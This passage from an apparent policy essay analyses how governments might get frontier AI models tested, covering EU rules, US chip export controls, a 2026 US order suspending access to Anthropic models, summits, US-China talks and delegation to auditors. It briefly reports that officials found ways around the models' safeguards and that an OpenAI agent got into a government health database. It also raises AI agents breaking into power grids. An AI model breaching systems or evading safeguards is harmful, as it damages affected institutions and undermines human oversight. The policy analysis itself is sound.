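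Suppose a developer earns 10 in Europe before the cost of a new European rule. Following the rule only in Europe costs 3, plus 2 to maintain a separate version of the product, which leaves 5. Following it everywhere costs 4 and leaves 6, so the developer adopts the European rule worldwide. If a separate version costs only 0.5, following the rule only in Europe leaves 6.5, so the developer does that instead. If following the rule only in Europe costs 12, more than the developer earns there, it does best to stay out of the European market.

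An EU requirement to test for dangerous capabilities should spread beyond Europe fairly easily, because a developer usually sells the same trained model everywhere and needs to test it only once. Duties to report incidents to the Commission or answer its questions don't spread this way. A firm can also release a model outside Europe before the European checks are complete.

Developers can respond to regulation by withholding products. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions directly, though they could still use products that others had built with them. Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection law, not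 the AI Act, so the episode shows that a large developer is willing to withhold a product from the EU, but not that the AI Act would lead it to do so.

### Chips: controlling what developers need

The United States can act much earlier, before a developer has a model. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required companies to get a licence to send chips above a certain performance level to China. The requirement also covers many chips made abroad, because the factories in Taiwan that produce them depend on American technology.

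The main measure of a chip's performance is the number of operations it can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The 2022 threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's H200 carries out about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

When an export control sets a precise threshold, a manufacturer knows exactly what it may sell. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met a performance threshold and also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, with slower connections. The Commerce Department removed the speed condition a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell below the performance threshold. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 too, then allowed sales again that summer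 in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. The following month, Commerce began reviewing licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its conditions included independent testing of the chips in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

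Chinese developers can also obtain computing power without licensed chip exports. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department disclosed a case against a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Developers can also rent computing power abroad, which the original controls did little to prevent, or buy Chinese chips, which are generally less capable but which export controls make more attractive. Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that they help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Supporters reply that China would have built its own industry anyway and that a delay is valuable while its chips are behind. The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that the US was willing to sell, which fits the supporters' view that China wants independence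 with or without the controls.

But chip controls do little to help a government get frontier models tested. The H200 conditions cover the chips and who buys them, not the safety of the models the buyers train. The Commerce Department could in principle make a licence depend on safety testing, but the American government has had a different aim. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, describes a federal policy of asserting influence over every layer of the AI industry, mainly to win a race with China. Under the substitution test set out earlier, a chip control adopted for that purpose could not replace a failed safety treaty.

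### The June 2026 access order

In June 2026, the United States applied export controls to a finished model. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 was released to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted.

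Three days later, the US government told Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that this covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. Separating users by nationality would have been difficult because many of them reach a model through another company's software, which may send requests automatically.

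The legal basis is only partly public. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and The National Law Review calls it the first known use of export control powers on a particular frontier model. But in its statement, Anthropic mentions only "national security authorities", without identifying the provision Commerce relied on or the conditions it had to meet.

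The reason for the order is also disputed. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order removed one source of a capability that users could easily get from another.

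*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that Commerce had lifted the controls, 19 days after the order, and had never explained them. The date comes from the trade press, not an official notice. Zafar also notes that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Without published reasons, outsiders can't rule out that the Pentagon dispute influenced the decision, though the timing doesn't prove a connection.

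Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before blocking a deployment. That would be slower than sending a letter, but it would give other developers a better idea of what might get their models withdrawn.

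### China's domestic rules

China regulates AI services available to its public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also oversees online content. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

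The Chinese assessments deal largely with the content a service might produce, including politically forbidden content, whereas the European duties on the most advanced models concern large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. A model could pass the Chinese assessment and still pose dangers that concern the EU, or fail it for reasons that no European regulator would accept. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and the AI Act has a similar gap.

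China can rely less on fines to enforce its rules. CERRE's report describes China's private firms as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives, so officials can influence a developer's decisions directly. They can also block a foreign service that does not comply. But the 2023 measures cover services offered inside mainland China, so they do little about a Chinese model that someone downloads and runs in another country.

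### Leakage

Activity that moves out of a law's reach is called leakage, a term economists often use for factories moving abroad to escape pollution limits. If a law reaches a share *a* of frontier development and a fraction *l* of that activity moves away, the remaining coverage is *a*(1 − *l*). In the worked example comparing the three routes, a law with 60 percent coverage and a competitive loss of 25 was worth 35, compared with 30 for delegation. The table shows how quickly leakage removes that advantage.

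| Share of covered activity that leaves | Remaining coverage | Worth of acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35 |
| One twelfth | 55% | 30 |
| One fifth | 48% | 23 |
| One half | 30% | 5 |

Delegation therefore becomes just as good if only one twelfth of the regulated activity leaves. The Brussels effect works in the other direction. If one fifth leaves, but developers responsible for 30 percent of the development that was never covered adopt the rule voluntarily, they add 0.3 × 40, or 12 percentage points, and coverage returns to 60 percent. The competitive loss would probably also shrink, since more foreign rivals would be following the same rule.

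How companies and customers can avoid a national measure depends on the measure. A developer can't escape the EU AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. It can give up European customers or keep its most capable model for internal use, and the second option may become more attractive if AI systems do more of a developer's own research. A law that applies to developers operating in a country could cover internal use. Some developers might leave in response, though data centres and thousands of staff are hard to move. The June order left Anthropic's customers free to switch to another company's model the same evening.

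### Why hosting developers matters

A government that hosts AI developers has powers that a government whose country is only a market for their models lacks. It can inspect developers' offices, question their staff under oath, prosecute their managers and order changes to a model before anyone outside the company has used it. The United States hosts developers, is a large market and has some control over the supply of chips, so it can choose among several kinds of leverage. The EU can fine a developer or exclude its model, but it can make similar demands about a company's internal operations only if the developer has people or equipment in Europe or wants to keep selling there.

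The United States acted faster than the European Commission in 2026. Anthropic complied with the American order the day it arrived, and European customers lost Fable 5 without their governments having any say. In November, the Commission was still asking about incidents from July. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Commission has to follow set procedures and state the legal basis for its requests, while Commerce gave no detailed reasons. A European withdrawal order would also remove a model only from the European market, whereas the American order ended up removing two models worldwide.

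However, a government that hosts AI developers bears most of the competitive loss if its rules slow them down. CERRE's report adds that a few powerful firms are easier to monitor but better able to capture the government that regulates them. A government with much control over its developers may therefore be reluctant to use it, and that reluctance may matter more than any gap in its legal powers.

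### Unilateral measures as bargaining pressure

A government may also act alone to get a better deal. In the game of two testing standards, government B held out because switching to A's test meant an adjustment loss of 6, which left it with −2 overall instead of 0. Suppose A now imposes an export control that lowers B's payoff by 3 until they agree. Holding out leaves B with −3, so it does better to adopt A's test and accept −2.

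For this to work, B has to believe that A will lift the control once B agrees and will keep it in place otherwise. The H200 decision weakened B's reason to believe the second part. The United States relaxed a control in return for a share of the revenue, so it can no longer trade the same concession for a Chinese commitment on testing. It could tighten the control again, but Chinese buyers would then have even more reason to switch to domestic chips.

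A country targeted by export controls can retaliate. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic components. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year, but neither accepted a common rule on AI.

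The EU applies pressure less directly. If developers have already adapted to the AI Act by the time governments negotiate, a common standard modelled on it would require few further changes from them, and they would have less reason to lobby against it. The EU is now renewing its push for a global agreement, as Uuk notes, so the Commission has another reason to enforce the Act. Other governments would have little reason to adopt rules that developers can safely ignore.

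## Negotiating with other governments: what has been agreed and where talks are stuck

The United States and China host nearly all frontier developers, but they have never jointly accepted a binding rule on frontier AI. Both have signed declarations, and they have held a bilateral dialogue on AI risks since September 2026. The significance of these steps depends on how close the talks are to an agreement that would get models tested.

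### What a binding agreement would need

The parties to a testing treaty would first have to agree which models to test. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be easy to write into a treaty, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation, so a fixed number would miss more and more dangerous models. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack unaided, would match the danger more closely. But it would require a common test, which would be hard to agree on while American testers look mainly for dangerous capabilities and Chinese testers look mainly for forbidden content.

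Any threshold would also become outdated quickly. An American president needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the models would have changed by the time enough countries had ratified. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a decision that binds every member, without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could let a technical body update the threshold in a similar way, though a government that expected to lose the vote would probably object.

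Verification is harder still. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and put seals on equipment. A large training run also leaves physical traces, since it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but outsiders can't tell from the electricity use whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware capable of showing the difference is years away. Even inspectors with full access to one model would not know whether its developer had a more capable one it hadn't shown them.

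The more a government can gain by cheating, the better the checks have to be. Suppose a government that secretly breaks the agreement gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if the others catch it, and they catch it with probability *v*. Its expected payoff from cheating is (1 − *v*)*g* − *vL*, compared with 0 for complying, so the agreement holds only if *v* is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). With a gain of 6 and a loss of 10, the others need to catch 6/16, or 37.5 percent, of breaches. If frontier AI becomes more valuable and the gain rises to 30, they need to catch 75 percent, so verification has to keep improving for the same agreement to hold.

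The parties could instead increase *L* by punishing breaches more severely, but someone would have to impose the punishment. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds a country in breach of its safeguards agreement, it reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China can each veto sanctions there, so neither has much to fear from the Council. Each would probably rely on its own retaliation, such as cutting off chips or rare earths, or on leaving the treaty. They showed in 2025 that they can hurt each other badly through retaliation, but most other governments have much less to threaten either country with.

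A treaty that left out either country would miss a large part of frontier development, yet each worries about what the other would gain from joining. In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed a formula for this worry. A deal is worth *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) to a government, where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is the weight it puts on the difference. In the game of two testing standards, the government that adopted the other's test gained 2 while its partner gained 4, so the deal is worth 2 − 2*k* to it. An ally with a *k* near 0 would sign, but a rival with a *k* above 1 would prefer no agreement, even though it would gain from the deal in absolute terms.

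*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by an Indian adviser on defence and technology policy, gives a practical reason for including China anyway. Applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese models that anyone can download, so rules that covered only Western developers would not reach those applications. The article also predicts that China would form a rival bloc with its own standards if a treaty left it out.

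### The summits

Governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023. They have also held separate talks at the Council of Europe and the UN, and the US and China have held talks with each other. The table shows whether each produced a text, whether that text is binding and whether the two main host countries joined.

| Process | Text | Binding? | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
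| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Declaration | No | Both |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Ministerial statement | No | United States only |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Statement | No | China only |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Declaration | No | Both |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty | Yes, for countries that ratify | United States signed but has not ratified; China took no part |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | General Assembly resolution | No | China supports them; the United States voted against the panel's membership |
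| Call for a global body, September 2026 | Joint statement | No | Neither |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | No | Both |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | None published | No | Both, by the American account |

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep meeting and backed an international scientific report on the risks, but took on no duties regarding developers. The declaration was notable mainly because the United States and China both signed it, accepting that the danger was real.

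Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU went further by undertaking to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. A testing treaty would need such thresholds first. China sent a delegation but did not sign. Sixteen companies separately made safety commitments.

The thresholds never came. France, which hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and public access to AI. About sixty countries signed the final statement, including China, but the United States and Britain declined for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry, whereas the British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and had too little on national security. Revising the text to satisfy one of them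 would probably have put off the other.

In New Delhi in February 2026, nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration, and this time the United States, China and Britain were all among them. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The head of the American delegation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, still told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States had thus rejoined the other signatories by endorsing a text that committed it to very little. The declaration comes close to what Drezner calls a sham standard, which governments endorse and then ignore, but it differs in containing few commitments that they could ignore.

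### Treaty text and UN processes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty in the table. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention would do little for frontier testing even if the United States ratified it, because it exempts national security, leaves out most research and development on systems not yet in use, and lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies.

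The UN process is broader and less binding. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The dialogue produces a summary written by its chairs rather than a negotiated text. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

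The panel can do some work without American support. In September it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A shared account of such an incident would help negotiators, but the panel has no power to demand a developer's records, so it depends on what companies choose to disclose.

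Earlier UN talks on cyberattacks suggest how slow such a process can be. The Indian Express recounts that the first group of government experts met in 2004, and their successors took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's emergency response teams. The next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly split the work between a Russian-sponsored group and an American-backed one, and both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. A permanent UN body has since taken over, but there are still no binding rules. The writer thinks the norms helped anyway by building habits of consultation, but doubts that governments will have another ten years to learn how to handle AI.

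### September 2026 at the United Nations

Four years ago, five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most ambitious proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026, published by the President of the Republic of Finland), on 21 September.

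The signatories want developers to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. These proposals cover most parts of a testing treaty, but only in outline. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call neither creates an agency nor defines the thresholds.

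News reports differ on how many countries signed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) gives 21, while enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, gives 22. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), from the Finnish president's office, gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. They include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The figure of 21 probably includes the EU alongside the 20 countries, while the figure of 22 seems to be the number of leaders. The call remained open, so later totals may be higher.

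Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to join. The United States, China, Britain, France and India were not on the list at its launch, according to Hindustan Times. The signatories therefore host very little frontier development. They could still require testing as a condition of selling models in their markets, and a common standard would give them more influence than 20 separate ones. But they can't inspect a developer in California or Hangzhou without the host government's help.

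*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Stubb said he preferred the same model within the UN but wanted to leave the question open, so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN. enikos.gr interprets this as a reference to Trump's scepticism about the UN. The call does not ask for a slowdown or pause in development, which should make it easier to sign.

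Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already act under existing AI and computer crime laws, and that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. He is partly right, since governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate. But the EU's exemption for research before release would remain, and his approach would not help countries whose laws don't reach the developers.

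Two days after the launch, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. French diplomats argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the Council about the risks. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

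None of this changed the American position. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and later wrote that the United States rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". Washington has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. China publicly takes nearly the opposite position. It wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which The Indian Express says many developing countries find attractive. Beijing risks little by supporting a body that the United States will block, so its support is not good evidence that it would admit inspectors.

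### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the November meeting, but no regular talks followed.

Talks on AI between the United States and China started again when Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to alert each other to incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but that it is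 unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

A channel like this could be valuable even without a treaty. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and an early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But a government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. The Commission learned of some of the summer's incidents from the press, and to avoid the same problem, Washington would need American developers to report incidents quickly.

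Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the talks on the channel, spoke about its agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is as close as the two governments have come to discussing pre-release testing together. But exchanging methods is much less than agreeing to use them, and Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. A week later, it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

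Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that, under their understanding, humans should "always be involved" when AI makes any military decision, and AI should not act on its own in major military actions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

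But the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions. The leaders did put other things in writing that week, issuing a four-point declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, on subjects including strategic stability, oil supplies and UN reform, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

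Bessent's wording also leaves a lot open. Its first half covers any military decision, while the second covers only major actions. An officer who approves a machine's target list in ten seconds is "involved" but has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had said how it would apply the understanding.

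Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. Trump gave no details of the guardrails' content or timing. According to Realitatea, when he was asked in an NBC interview what the minimum safeguards would be, he said the two leaders had not gone into definitions.

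The United States and China are still competing over AI. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* reports that the Commerce Department has moved to restrict chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent argues that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against Chinese models that could be used in cyberattacks. Sensitivity to relative gains, which Grieco calls *k*, is still high, so agreements that give one side an advantage will be hard to reach. An alert channel helps both sides about equally, which may be why they agreed on it first.

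### Waiting for a crisis

Some observers think only a disaster will produce a serious agreement. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only when a crisis makes the costs of inaction too great to ignore. On the military side, Liao expects repeated fatal mistakes "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

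Two past cases give them some support. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. It took effect a month later.

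The summer of 2026 tested the same idea with a milder crisis. The Hugging Face attack helped prompt the Finnish and Norwegian call. Within about two months of the attack's disclosure, the Security Council met and the two rivals agreed on an alert channel. None of these steps committed anyone to testing. Supporters of the crisis view can answer that the shock wasn't big enough because nobody died, but they could call the shock too small after almost any incident, which makes the view difficult to disprove.

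Relying on a crisis to produce a treaty is also dangerous. If the worst predictions about AI are right, governments might not be able to recover from the first disaster. Even a smaller one might not lead to a treaty, because a frightened government tends to use the powers it already has, as the United States did when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models three days after their release. Both the hotline and the accident convention drew on years of earlier diplomacy and technical work. Chernobyl's neighbours could adopt the convention in five months partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. This is a reason to draft AI agreements now, even if no government will sign them yet.

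### Narrow and conditional agreements

The partial test ban of 1963 shows how governments can reach an agreement by leaving out what they can't check. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside each other's territory, so they banned those. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out, and both countries continued them for decades.

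The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in 2025, asks governments to agree on a few things that AI systems must never do or be used for. The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list, but CoinGeek, a trade publication, reports several of its examples, including giving AI authority over nuclear launches, using it for mass surveillance and social scoring, and releasing cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

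The United States and China could accept some of these examples much more easily than others. Nobody can check from outside whether a country has let software control its nuclear weapons, but few leaders want to hand over that power, so the gain from cheating, *g*, is small and weak verification may be enough. That is probably why Biden and Xi could agree in 2024 to keep those weapons under human control. A ban on mass surveillance would require China to give up something it already does. Limits on faster military decisions are somewhere in between, because a commander whose forces wait for human approval could lose to one whose forces don't. The Shenzhen understanding therefore needs more verification than the 2024 statement, and so far it has none.

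Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, an obstacle that conditional agreements address. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Under the treaty, governments would agree now to stop the most dangerous training later if their AI safety institutes judged that humans were close to losing control of AI.

An invented example shows why a pause triggered by a warning could attract a sceptical government. Suppose a pause costs each government 30 and prevents harm worth 100 if the danger is real. A worried government that puts the chance of real danger at 80 percent values an immediate pause at 80 − 30 = 50. A sceptical one that puts it at 10 percent values the pause at 10 − 30 = −20 and refuses. Now suppose the pause begins only after a reliable warning, so that each government bears the cost only if the danger is real and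 then gains 100 − 30 = 70. The worried government values this at 0.8 × 70 = 56 and the sceptical one at 0.1 × 70 = 7, so both sign without first having to agree on how likely the danger is.

The result depends on the warning being reliable. If it also goes off with probability *f* when there is no danger, the sceptic's value falls to 7 − 0.9 × 30*f*, or 7 − 27*f*, and the sceptic refuses the treaty once *f* exceeds about 26 percent. A trigger that misses real danger would make the treaty less useful to both parties. They would also have to decide who declares that the condition has been met, and a government whose developers were in the lead would then have a strong reason to dispute the declaration.

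A treaty can also take effect only once certain countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, so no country risked being bound alone. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a stricter condition, requiring ratification by 44 named countries. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so it has never entered into force. An AI treaty that named the United States and China in this way would protect each from being bound without the other, but would also let either block it.

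The Indian Express proposes combining several agreements rather than relying on one treaty. Countries with frontier laboratories would pass binding national laws, an international threshold would trigger testing, and governments would have to share incident reports. Only the most capable systems would face IAEA-style inspections, based on monitoring computation. Middle powers would set up the arrangement and leave room for the two largest powers to join later. If one part were blocked, the rest could still go ahead, but the national laws would have to come from the same governments that now resist the treaty.

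### Which talks are moving

The summit series is the clearest case of stalled talks, meaning talks that continue or recur without producing binding commitments from the countries that host frontier developers. It has met four times in a little over two years, and its one attempt to set shared thresholds disappeared between the Seoul and Paris summits. The UN dialogue is also stalled, though the scientific panel is producing work that later negotiators could use. The Council of Europe finished its treaty, but the treaty would hardly affect frontier testing. The Finnish and Norwegian call has not yet led to negotiations.

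At the UN, at least, the United States seems to be rejecting international control of AI altogether rather than holding out for better terms. Trump said in Shenzhen that the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA, and Kratsios objects to international control as such. A more generous threshold or a cheaper test would not address that objection, but a change of president might, as might a format that doesn't look like global governance.

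The talks between Washington and Beijing are one such format, and they are moving slowly. Within three months the two governments went from a dialogue and an alert channel to a spoken understanding on military decisions and a promise of joint guardrails. None of this is binding and most of it is undefined, so the talks could still stall. Published terms for the alert channel would be the easiest sign of progress to check, because they would require no inspectors and little technology. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Støre hopes that the G7 and Britain, which will hold the next G20 presidency, will take up his call for a global body, but Britain had not signed the call when he launched it.

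## Delegating to firms, auditors and standards bodies

A government can delegate the testing of frontier models without another government's agreement and without hiring many testers, but it then depends on organizations whose interests differ from its own. Economists call this a principal-agent relation. The government is the principal, and the developer, auditor or standards body that does the testing is the agent. The agent knows much more than the government about how well the testing went.

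### What a government gains and gives up

Expertise and speed are the usual reasons to delegate. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that ordinary regulation can keep up with frontier AI. His example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. Many thresholds that lawmakers wrote before these models existed would have missed them, although the models were clearly at the frontier. A private body could change its tests without waiting for a legislature. Ball also expects a specialised body to know more about the firms it oversees than a general regulator would, and to oversee them more cheaply.

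Private bodies also work across borders more easily than governments. A certifier that has tested a model for one country can offer the same results to another, so Ball thinks private governance is the approach most likely to help international cooperation in the long run.

Delegation is also politically easier. A president can endorse an industry scheme quickly, without a vote in Congress or a fight with developers, and can blame the company if a model later causes harm.

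In return, the government accepts some agency slack. An auditor may do less than it promised because nobody is watching, which economists call moral hazard. The government may also pick a careless auditor because it can't tell careless auditors from careful ones, a problem called adverse selection.

To limit slack, a government can select its agents carefully, require reports from them, audit some of their work and take the task back if they do it badly. But agents choose what to put in their reports, and audits need the expert staff that the government had hoped to do without. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described a less demanding method, in which legislators wait for "fire alarms", meaning complaints from outsiders, instead of sending out "police patrols" to inspect everything. In frontier AI, a complaint might come from an employee who knows that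 a developer skipped a test, or from a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into. Outsiders can report a broken promise only if they know what the developer promised.

Scholars disagree about how easily a government can take back a task it has delegated. Daugirdas argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private bodies take part only as long as governments let them. One of her examples is the International Accounting Standards Board, which was set up by professional associations from ten countries. More than a hundred countries had adopted its standards by 2010, and governments placed a Monitoring Board over it after criticism grew. She also cites the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, after which a senior official said the company doesn't get to "make the rules".

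Both examples show that governments can discipline private bodies, but no government took over the work in either case, and the accounting board still writes the standards. Mueller's account of ICANN suggests that taking a task back becomes harder with time, so a government may find it easier to add supervision later than to end a delegation.

### The governor's dilemma

*Competence versus Control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) describes the governor's dilemma. A government delegates because the agent can do something it can't, such as test a model or win engineers' trust. That same competence makes the agent hard to control, because the government can't easily judge its work or replace it. Tight control can also make the agent less effective. For example, an auditor who must follow a detailed government checklist can't look for dangers the government didn't anticipate.

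An invented example shows the trade-off. Let *s* be the agent's competence, from 0 to 1, and *b* the strength of its conflict of interest. Suppose the agent skips or distorts a share *bs* of its work, because a stronger conflict gives it more reason to cut corners and greater competence makes it harder to catch. It then delivers a share *q* = *s*(1 − *bs*) of the promised testing, where *q* has the same meaning as in the earlier comparison of the three routes. The last column again assumes that the arrangement covers 80 percent of development and that monitoring costs 10.

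| Agent | *s* | *b* | *q* | Worth of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing itself | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 6 |
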